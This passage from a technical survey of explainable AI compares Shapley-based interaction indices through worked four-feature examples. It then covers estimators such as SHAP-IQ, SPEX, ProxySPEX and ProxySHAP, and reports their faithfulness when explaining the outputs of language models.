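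The 1999 index gives each feature its Shapley value of 1/4. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the other two features are both present and 0 otherwise. The index gives that case a weight of 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3. The scores for the four features and six pairs add up to 4/4 + 6/3 = 3, three times the model's output.

### SHAP interaction values for trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, adapted the 1999 index for explaining predictions. They wanted to separate main effects from interactions, which single-feature scores mix together. Their SHAP interaction values form a table with one row and one column for each feature. Each pair's index, I(ij), is split equally between two cells, and the diagonal contains what remains of the feature's Shapley value:

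Φ_ij = I(ij)/2

Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ over j ≠ i of Φ_ij

Each row therefore adds up to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table adds up to the prediction minus its baseline.

One of their examples is a decision tree that returns a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. Knowing that a patient has one of the symptoms raises it to 40. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 30, and the discrete derivative is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. The table is then:

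| | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point increase in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This supports dividing an interaction equally between two features that play the same role, but participants could not give credit to the pair itself, so the study did not test the table.

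SHAP interaction values became practical because TreeSHAP can compute them exactly. For each feature, the algorithm runs once with that feature always present and once with it always absent. Half the change in another feature's Shapley value between the two runs is the interaction value for that pair. Lundberg and colleagues report that ordinary TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Computing interaction values takes longer, by a factor proportional to the number of features.

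*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) states that, to its authors' knowledge, these values were the first local approach to interactions that went beyond listing a tree's decision paths. But contextual decomposition had already produced interaction scores for individual texts in 2018.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's price prediction for a property in San Francisco. The property's latitude and longitude both had positive Shapley values. When the explanation included pairs, latitude's positive effect disappeared and the combination of the two coordinates received the credit, because identifying the city takes both.

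In the four-feature example, each pair's 1/3 is split between two cells, with 1/6 in each. Each feature's main effect is 1/4 − 3/6 = −1/4, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. The main effects are negative because the pairs total 2, so the diagonal must total −1 for the whole matrix to sum to 1.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the Shapley-Taylor index to prevent larger interactions from affecting the main effects in this way. The user first chooses the highest order k that the explanation will include. Groups with fewer than k features get their dividend. A group S with exactly k features gets an average of its discrete derivatives:

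ST(S) = (k/n) · Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where n is the number of features, t is the number in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from n − 1.

The extra condition, the interaction distribution axiom, requires that in a unanimity game for a group T, any smaller group within T gets zero if it has fewer than k features. In the rest of the proof, the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that includes a feature from outside T. If T has fewer than k features, only T itself can receive credit, so efficiency gives it the full 1. If T has t ≥ k features, the credit must go to the groups of k features within T. By symmetry they share it equally, so each gets 1/C(t, k). Linearity extends the result to every other value function.

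In the four-feature example, each feature gets 0 and each of the six pairs gets 1/6. These scores can also be derived by adding the features in random order. For each order, the index computes a pair's discrete derivative just before the first of its two features is added. The derivative is 1 only if the other two features have already been added, which happens in one sixth of the orders. The 1999 index treats the pair as one player among three, which is added last in one third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3.

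The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Let G(x) be the expected output if each feature is present independently with probability x. For k = 2, the series with its exact remainder is

G(1) = G(0) + G′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − x)·G″(x) dx

The first derivative at 0 is the sum of the single-feature scores, and the integral is the sum of the pair scores. In the example, G(x) = x⁴, so G′(0) = 0. The integral of (1 − x)·12x² is 1, which is divided among the six pairs. For k = 1, the remainder is the average slope from 0 to 1, which is Owen's formula for the Shapley value.

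### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg generalised SHAP interaction values to groups of any size. Their n-Shapley values start from the ordinary Shapley values and add one order at a time. At order n, groups of n features get their 1999 index, I(S). Smaller groups get a correction:

Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B_(n − s) · Σ of I(S ∪ K) over all K outside S with n − s features

Here s is the number of features in S, and the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. Fumagalli and colleagues note that these are the only weights that make the values add up to the prediction at every order.

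For n = 2, the rule subtracts half of each pair's index from the scores of its two features, which gives the SHAP interaction values again. In the four-feature example, the 1999 index is 1/4 for a single feature, 1/3 for a pair, 1/2 for a triple and 1 for all four. The n-Shapley values are then:

| Highest order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
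| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, each feature belongs to three triples, so its score at order 3 is −1/4 + (1/6)·(3/2) = 0. Every row adds up to 1 when each score is counted once for every group of that size. The values in the last row equal the dividends, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this always happens when the order equals the number of features.

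At order 2, a dividend of 1 for a group of t features gives each of its pairs 1/(t − 1) and each of its features −(t − 2)/(2t). For a group of 20 features, the pairs get +10 in total and the single features get −9 in total. These still sum to 1, but both are much larger than 1 in magnitude.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai and colleagues started from KernelSHAP's regression, whose solution is the Shapley value. Faith-Shap extends the regression to scores E(T) for all groups of up to k features, by minimizing

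Σ over S of π(S) · [v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k, of E(T)]²

The weights π are the same as in KernelSHAP and guarantee efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that satisfies all four axioms and is the best fit for some choice of positive weights.

For the four-feature example, let each feature score a and each pair b. The explanation predicts a when one feature is present, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three, while the correct output is 0 each time. The total weights of these three sizes are 1, 3/4 and 1, so Faith-Shap minimizes

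a² + ¾·(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)²

subject to 4a + 6b = 1. The solution is a = −1/5 and b = 3/10. For a dividend of 1 belonging to any group of t features, where t is at least 2, the corresponding shares are

each feature: −2(t − 2) / [t(t + 1)]

each pair: 6 / [t(t + 1)]

With a group of 20, the pairs get about +2.7 in total and the single features −1.7, so they cancel less than with n-Shapley values.

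Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as a way to avoid the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, but requiring an index to be a best fit is also an extra condition. Its purpose is clear for readers who want to predict what happens when features are missing, but less clear for those who want to know what each feature does by itself.

Faith-Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, including the empty and full sets. It replaces efficiency with a version of 2-efficiency, the rule about merging two players that characterises the Banzhaf value. For the largest groups in the explanation, its values equal the Banzhaf interaction index. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the same solution had already appeared in research on approximating functions of on/off variables. In the example, each feature gets −1/4 and each pair 1/4, with a constant of 3/16. The explanation gives 11/16 for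 the full input instead of 1, because it no longer has to match the function exactly there.

The indices satisfy these conditions:

| Index | Linearity, symmetry and dummy | Efficiency | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index (1999) | Yes | No | Recursive axiom |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | Interaction distribution |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Built from the 1999 index, and equal to it for the largest groups |
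| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | Best fit |
| Faith-Banzhaf | Yes | No | Best fit and 2-efficiency |

SHAP interaction values belong to the third row, as n-Shapley values of order 2.

### What the scores tell a reader

A reader can use each set of scores to estimate the model's output when some of the four features are missing, by adding up the scores of the features and pairs that are present, plus the constant for Faith-Banzhaf. The model's actual output is 0 unless all four features are present.

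| Index | Each feature | Each pair | One present | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/4 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The 1999 scores are averages, not shares of the output. A feature contributes 1/4 on average, and the presence of one feature raises another's average contribution by 1/3.

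Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature a score of 0, which is correct because no feature has an effect alone. The score of 1/6 for each pair is easier to misread. A pair has no effect alone either, and its score is a share of the interaction among all four features. A reader who took the score literally would expect three features, which form three pairs, to produce an output of 0.5.

The negative scores from n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap are coefficients of a curve that has to stay near 0 for up to three features and then reach 1 at four, so they do not mean that any feature lowers the output. Together with the pair scores, they follow the model more closely than Shapley-Taylor does, but neither number has a simple meaning by itself. The weighted error that Faith-Shap minimizes is 0.14 for Faith-Shap, 0.15 for n-Shapley values and 0.27 for Shapley-Taylor.

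The n-Shapley values come close because they are also a kind of best fit, which here minimizes the error over subsets of one and three features and ignores subsets of two. Fumagalli and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for pairs, but only tested the corresponding formula for larger groups by experiment. Faith-Shap is therefore not the only Shapley-based index with a least-squares justification, but it is the only efficient one that gives a positive, finite weight to subsets of every size except the empty and full sets.

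### Inflated interactions and changed signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised the 1999 index for exaggerating interactions. One of their examples is the function

x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3

where each feature is either 0 or 1. They expected main effects of 1 each, with the interaction c divided equally among the three pairs, and this is what Shapley-Taylor gives. The 1999 index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in total. The exaggeration increases with the size of the interaction. For a product of n features, the pairs' scores add up to n/2, although the output is only 1.

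Subtracting these pair scores from the Shapley values, as SHAP interaction values do, restores the total but can reverse the sign of a main effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues state that each main effect becomes 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6. With c = 12, each feature has a main effect of −1, although adding it always raises the output. The later Faith-Shap gives the same numbers for this function, so the criticism applies to it too.

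Their other example is majority voting with three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The discrete derivative of a pair is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the 1999 index gives every pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this unreasonable for a function that depends entirely on combinations. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair.

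Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values again agree, giving 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, which hides the interactions completely. Their explanation still fits better than Shapley-Taylor's. It predicts 1/3 for one feature and 2/3 for two, when the correct outputs are 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one feature but predicts only 1/3 for two. In this example, no second-order explanation both fits closely and shows the interactions clearly.

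### Does Shapley-Taylor favour the largest groups?

Tsai and colleagues objected that Shapley-Taylor gives too much credit to the largest groups in an explanation. It scores each smaller group using only the model's outputs when all features outside that group are absent. Effects that appear only when more features are present go to the largest groups, which cannot represent all of them.

Tsai and colleagues give the example of a team of 11 people. One person alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 for each member, minus p for each pair of members, because some pairs do not cooperate well. They argue that a sensible explanation would give about 1 to each person and −p to each pair. The table includes n-Shapley values, which can be calculated from their figures for the 1999 index.

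| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

When p is 0.2, the full team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. A single person also earns 0, so Shapley-Taylor has nothing to distribute and all its scores are zero. But a group of five earns 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3, and Faith-Shap's scores predict 2.84 for it.

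In a second example, a family of 11 invests in wind turbines. One member alone earns 3, because the family already owns a turbine and has no building costs. When more members join, everyone has to pay for construction, but the price per turbine falls as the order grows. Shapley-Taylor gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29, as if members reduced each other's earnings. Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair +0.07.

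Both examples favor Faith-Shap because the payoff follows one smooth rule except when exactly one person takes part, and Shapley-Taylor takes its scores for individuals from that case. A score of 0 is still correct as a measure of what one person can earn alone, but the examples show how much Shapley-Taylor can depend on a few unusual inputs. This matters for language models, where a feature by itself means a text with every other word missing, which a model may never have seen in training.

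### Negation and question answering

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, using a hundred test examples. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. Less obviously, "crisp" had a stronger effect next to an "A" at the start of a review, and "make" weakened the effect of "terrific" in a sentence about an actor's effort. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that the network gives less weight to praise in the third person because reviewers usually write about their own reactions.

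They also studied QANet, a network that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Earlier work had examined whether such networks ignore important words in the question, but not which words in the paragraph the networks connect with the question words. Pair scores can show this. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph. In another, "total touchdowns" in the question matched the same phrase in the paragraph.

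Computing the index exactly takes too long for inputs of this length, so Dhamdhere and colleagues first used an attribution method to select a few influential words, then measured interactions only among those. This shortcut can miss words whose effects appear only in combination. It would leave out both features of the XOR network from the previous section, for instance, because integrated gradients gave them scores of zero.

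Tsai and colleagues mention question answering as a reason to want interaction scores, but their text experiments used only film reviews. They explained a version of BERT that reads the first two sentences of a review and predicts the probability that it is positive. For a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the model predicted a probability of 0.992. Faith-Shap gave "Never" a score of −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but their interaction was +0.818. The pair also ranked first under Shapley-Taylor, with 1.077, and the 1999 index, with 1.166.

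Another review described the "only good" element of a film. "Only" and "good" each had a positive effect alone, but their interaction was negative. In a third review, "appalling" and "waste" each had a negative score, but their interaction was positive, as with "bad" and "awful" in the first section.

The indices usually agreed on the main pair in these examples, so the examples are weak evidence for choosing one index over another. The single-word scores differ more in meaning. Tsai and colleagues dismiss the Shapley-Taylor scores as trivial because each is just the model's prediction for a one-word text minus its prediction for an empty text. Both sets of examples also consist of cases the researchers found interesting, so they show that the methods can find negation but not how often they do.

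### What choosing an index commits one to

Choosing an index means deciding which contexts matter when measuring an interaction. With four features, a pair can have neither, one or both of the other two features present. The indices divide the weight among these cases as follows:

| Index | Neither present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1999 index and n-Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
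| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last column gives the pair scores from the four-feature example, where a pair has an effect only if both other features are present. The pattern is similar for longer inputs. Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to nearly empty inputs, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give the most to inputs about half full, and the 1999 index and n-Shapley values weight all sizes equally. Someone who distrusts a model's behaviour on nearly empty inputs therefore has a reason to avoid Shapley-Taylor, but it might suit a model whose inputs are naturally sparse, such as lists of symptoms that are mostly absent.

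A pair's score depends on the highest order of interaction included in the explanation as well as on the index. If the explanation of the four-feature model includes triples, each pair's score changes from 1/6 to 0 under Shapley-Taylor, from 1/3 to −1/6 under n-Shapley values, and from 3/10 to −1/5 under Faith-Shap. The last of these comes from tables of coefficients for several indices in *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025). Because a positive score can become negative even when the model and input stay the same, anyone who reports such a score should also report the highest order.

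Fumagalli and colleagues consider this dependence on the order a drawback of Faith-Shap, because each order requires a new fit. The n-Shapley values also change with the order, but they all come from one fixed set of values defined in 1999, so it is easier to see how one order leads to the next.

If two of the efficient indices give different scores for the same prediction at the same order, the recovery theorem implies that the model must contain interactions larger than the explanation can represent. Matching scores don't rule out such interactions, because Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values of order 2 treat three-way interactions identically.

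As a broader check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model of the same order as the explanation. If it easily matches the original model, an explanation of that order is generally trustworthy. Matching the original's predictions is stronger evidence than matching its accuracy, because two equally accurate models can use different features.

Researchers have not settled on one index. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) implemented all the indices described here in the software package *shapiq*. For machine learning, they prefer the efficient Shapley-based indices to Faith-Banzhaf, because the Shapley-based ones range from the Shapley value at order 1 to the dividends at the highest order. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) still derives separate formulas for Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor.

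## Interactions at the scale of language models, 2023 to 2026

The indices in the previous section average over every subset of the features, so computing them exactly for n features takes 2^n runs of the model. That is 16,384 runs for 14 features, about a million for 20, and about 10^30 for 100 features, roughly one for each word in a paragraph. The number of groups is also an obstacle, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs but about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* reports that a 2024 benchmark for interaction methods still had no input with more than 20 features.

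### Estimating scores from a sample of subsets

The simplest estimators add the features one at a time in random orders, like the players in Shapley's games. For the 1999 index, an order helps to estimate a pair's score only if the two features are next to each other in it. With 14 features there are 91 pairs, and each order is useful for 13 of them.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to use every run of the model for every group. A pair's discrete derivative adds the outputs with both features or neither, and subtracts the outputs with only one. Any subset of the features therefore says something about every pair. Its output gets a plus sign for the pairs that are entirely inside or outside the subset, and a minus sign for the pairs that it splits. For a group S of s features, the formula is

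I(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^(s − k) · m(t − k) · [v(T) − v(none)]

where t is the number of features in T, k is the number of those that belong to S, and m is the weight that the index gives to a context of t − k other features. SHAP-IQ estimates this sum from a random sample of subsets. Only the weights differ between indices, so the same runs can serve for several of them. The estimates are correct on average, and their errors shrink as the sample grows.

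Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values on short inputs of 14 features each. The inputs were 50 film reviews classified by DistilBERT and 50 pictures classified by an image network. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than estimates from random orders for both the 1999 index and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, the existing regression-based estimator was more accurate on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on artificial functions of 30 features.

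A year later, Fumagalli and colleagues extended regression to the 1999 index with KernelSHAP-IQ. The method uses the fact that adding pairs to an explanation with single features subtracts, from its prediction for a subset T, half the index of every pair with exactly one member in T. In the "not good" example, the Shapley values of −2 and 0 predict −2 for "not" alone and 0 for "good" alone. The model gives 0 and +2, so both predictions are 2 too low. A pair index of −4 corrects both, because subtracting half of −4 adds 2.

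SHAP-IQ estimates interactions by adding some model outputs and subtracting others. On an additive model, all interactions are zero, but in a small sample the outputs do not cancel exactly, which leaves an error that grows with their size. KernelSHAP-IQ fits an additive model perfectly and so finds the zeros, but its regression normally needs at least as many model runs as it has unknown scores. For 1,000 features and their pairs, that is 500,500 runs, and solving such a large regression is also slow.

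### The output as a Fourier sum

Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues designed SPEX to find the important groups without listing all the others. They start by writing the value function as a different kind of sum:

v(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

Each group T has a coefficient F(T), which enters with a plus sign if an even number of its features are present and with a minus sign if the number is odd. This is the Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables. The coefficients come from a similar formula:

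F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(S)

For "not good", the coefficients are +1 for "not", −1 for the pair, and 0 for "good" and the empty group. When only "good" is present, "not" contributes +1. The pair has one word present, an odd number, so its −1 changes sign and the total is +2. When both words are present, "not" changes sign and the pair does not, so each contributes −1 and the total is −2.

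Simple formulas turn these coefficients into the indices of the previous sections. For instance, multiplying the coefficient of a group of s features by (−2)^s gives its Banzhaf interaction index. For the two words in "not good", this is 4 × (−1) = −4. Someone who knows the coefficients can therefore decide later which index to report.

Kang and colleagues had tried a similar search with dividends, but small irregularities in the model's outputs made it impractical. The dividend of a group of ten features is a sum of 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs. If each output has independent noise of size 1, the dividend has noise of size 32. A Fourier coefficient for ten features uses the same 1,024 outputs but divides their sum by 1,024, which reduces the noise to 1/32.

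The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. Without an assumption like this, nobody could recover 2^n unknown coefficients from a few thousand runs.

### Finding the large coefficients

SPEX searches for them in five steps:

1. Generate 256 masks, each of which hides some of the features. To do this, give every feature a random code of eight bits and number the masks from 0 to 255 in binary. A feature is present in a mask if its code and the mask's number have a 1 in the same place an odd number of times.
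2. Run the model on all 256 masked inputs and apply the Fourier formula to the outputs. This gives 256 totals. Each of the 2^n coefficients goes into exactly one of them.
3. Choose a list of features and reverse them in every mask, so that those present become absent and the other way round. Then run the model again. A coefficient keeps its size but changes sign if its group contains an odd number of features from the list. Repeat this with other lists.
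4. For each total, use the pattern of sign changes to work out which group its largest coefficient belongs to, and estimate the coefficient.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the remainders again.

The fourth step works best if a total contains only one large coefficient. If 100 large coefficients fall at random into 256 totals, each has about a two-thirds chance of being the only large one in its total. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of masks, which raises the chance that this happens in at least one set to about 97 percent. The subtraction in the last step can then separate some of the large coefficients that share a total.

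The lists in the third step have to distinguish groups of features as well as single features. Ten lists would be enough to find a single feature among 1,000. The features could be numbered in binary, with one list for each digit containing every feature that has a 1 in that position. The sign changes would then give the digits of the feature's number. This scheme fails for groups, because features 1 and 2 together produce the same sign changes as feature 3.

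SPEX takes its lists from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed for digital communication. It lets a receiver reconstruct a message even if noise has changed some of the bits. Here the message is the group's membership, and the noise comes from the smaller coefficients in the same total. Kang and colleagues chose a code that corrects up to five errors, and each member of the group counts as one error. The basic decoder can therefore identify a pair even if three of the signs are wrong, but it can identify a group of five only if every sign is right.

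For inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 features, this takes 55 lists and 43,008 runs of the model, a tiny fraction of the runs needed to try every subset. The method saves no runs on short inputs. For 14 features, it takes 21,504 runs, although there are only 16,384 subsets.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified film reviews, and the features were words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were the articles' sentences. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph, and the features were the paragraph's words. For both question sets, the value function measured how likely the model was to give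 its original answer when some of the text was missing.

The measure of faithfulness was R squared on 10,000 random masks per input. It is 1 if the explanation predicts every output exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. The last column of the table shows the best result among Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor where Kang and colleagues could compute them.

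| Input | SPEX | Banzhaf values | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
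| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | |

*SPEX* reports an advantage of up to 20 percent over single-feature methods on long inputs. On inputs too long for the interaction indices, the gain in R squared ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. On shorter inputs, the best interaction index did about as well as SPEX and sometimes slightly better, so the main benefit of SPEX is that it still works when listing all the pairs takes too long.

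SPEX's explanations were also compact. For reviews of more than 1,024 words, they used 82 coefficients on average and still predicted the outputs better than the single-word scores did. On DROP, however, SPEX left almost half the variation in the outputs unexplained, so the interactions it reports for such a task may be real but are only part of what the model responds to.

KernelSHAP often had a negative R squared on long inputs, meaning that its predictions were worse than always predicting the average. The test puts it at a disadvantage because each random mask keeps each feature with probability one half. This matches the weights of the Banzhaf value, whereas KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value.

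This choice of masks also limits what the test can show about long texts. In a text of 1,000 words, nearly all random masks hide between 450 and 550 words, replacing each with a marker for an unknown word. People do not write such texts, so a high R squared is weak evidence of how the model's output would change if only the word "not" were missing from the complete text. In a test closer to this case, Kang and colleagues removed only the few features that each explanation identified as most influential. On long inputs, removing the features selected by SPEX changed the output more than removing those selected by single-feature methods.

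### Human annotations and a modified puzzle

Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question in HotpotQA, at most three per question. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions were marked. SPEX had a higher share than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf at every sample size. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three marked sentences. This suggests that the model was combining the right facts, though a model that had learned the answer in training could answer without using the marked sentences.

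Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study why OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fails a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma. In their version, the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track, so pulling the lever is pointless and may strain the person who pulls it. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original problem too well and did not adjust to the new facts.

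A smaller Llama model got only 11.8 percent right, but for different reasons. Several words in the final sentence, about stretching, lowered the score of the correct answer, even though the sentence should have made that answer more obvious. The words "you haven't yet" also had a strong three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues confirmed that the sentence was harmful by deleting it, which raised accuracy, though only to 20.8 percent.

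### ProxySPEX: boosted trees in place of the model

Running a large model tens of thousands of times to explain one answer often takes too much compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a second regularity. When a group of features has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups made by removing one feature usually have large coefficients too. Among the largest coefficients for 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, this was true more than 80 percent of the time on average.

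This pattern can appear even when the smaller groups have no effects of their own. For example, a function that returns 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero dividend, which belongs to the triple. But all eight of its Fourier coefficients, from the empty group to the triple, have a magnitude of 1/8. The hierarchy is therefore partly a property of the Fourier transform. It is still useful for a search, because finding a small group gives a clue to a larger one.

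Decision trees are good at finding interactions, because after splitting on one feature, a tree looks for a second that matters once the first is known. ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, runs the language model on each masked version, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Each tree is fitted to the errors of those before it. The trees then stand in for the language model and take almost no time to run.

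ProxySPEX converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. If a tree has one split and returns 0 when a word is absent and 2 when it is present, the constant is the average of the two outputs, 1, and the word's coefficient is half their difference, (0 − 2)/2 = −1. For deeper trees, ProxySPEX repeats this calculation at every split. It then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the faithfulness.

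In tests on texts of up to 512 words, articles of up to 128 sentences and captioned images, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful on average than LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs increased, because it has no terms for interactions. ProxySPEX also needs time to train its trees, so overall it was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP. The speedup should be greater for larger models, which take longer to run.

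The trees can miss a group of features that matters when its subgroups do not. In the earlier coin-flip example, knowing how one coin landed does not help predict whether the two match, so splitting on either coin alone does not improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions in which only groups of five features had nonzero coefficients. SPEX can find such groups without first detecting their subgroups, so it is the safer choice for these functions if there is enough compute to run it.

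### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees' mistakes

ProxySPEX explains the trees, and any mistake they make about the language model goes into the explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), by Santo Thies and colleagues, introduces a method that tries to correct this. ProxySHAP uses the linearity axiom, which allows an interaction score to be split in two:

score for the model = score for the trees + score for the trees' errors

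The first part is exact. An input reaches a given leaf of a tree only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. A formula gives the leaf's contribution to any group's score, and adding up the contributions from all the leaves gives the total. The time this takes grows with the number of leaves. ProxySPEX's method can take exponentially longer as trees get deeper, so it has to limit their depth.

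For the second part, ProxySHAP applies SHAP-IQ to the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. This reduces SHAP-IQ's main weakness, its noise, which is proportional to the size of the numbers it works with. If the trees' errors are usually a tenth the size of the model's outputs, the noise is about a tenth of what it would be without the trees.

The correction works well for single features, and often for pairs, but it can make the scores of larger groups worse. Thies and colleagues prove that, for groups of k ≥ 2 features, the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1) divided by the number of runs. This happens because a few subsets rarely appear in the sample but have a large influence on the score. Suppose an estimator picks a subset size at random, then a random subset of that size. With 100 features, the chance of drawing the subset that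 contains only one particular pair is about 1 in 500,000, so the estimator has to multiply the output for that subset by about 5,000 when it appears. For a particular triple, the factor is about 167,000, and a single draw can outweigh the rest of the sample.

Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k − 1). For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 runs. When they explained CLIP's scores for 200 captioned photographs, with about 60 to 72 features each, the correction made the method about ten times slower and did not improve the results.

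In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and captioned images, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods, which were ProxySPEX for small numbers of runs and KernelSHAP-IQ for large numbers. For many of the tables, the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees, which other boosted trees can easily imitate. But ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks and artificial functions.

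The scores can be checked against exact values only for some inputs. Thies and colleagues tried every subset for inputs of up to 25 features, and for longer ones they relied on models with a known structure, such as trees. The result is therefore stronger evidence of ProxySHAP's accuracy on tables with many features than on long documents.

The language models in all these tests were also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. DistilBERT only classifies text, and the Llama models had at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini was larger, but it appears in a single example. These experiments therefore don't show whether the answers of the strongest models depend on equally few interactions. Computation is a further difficulty, since explaining one answer about a 500-word text takes about 36,000 runs of the model at the largest sample size that Butler and colleagues used for ProxySPEX.

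### Attention heads as features

SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP use only a model's outputs, so two networks that always produce the same outputs get the same interactions, however differently they compute them. An explanation can predict the effect of every mask without describing the mechanism, so Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. ProxySPEX can also help with that study directly, because its features can be anything a researcher can switch off, not just parts of the input.

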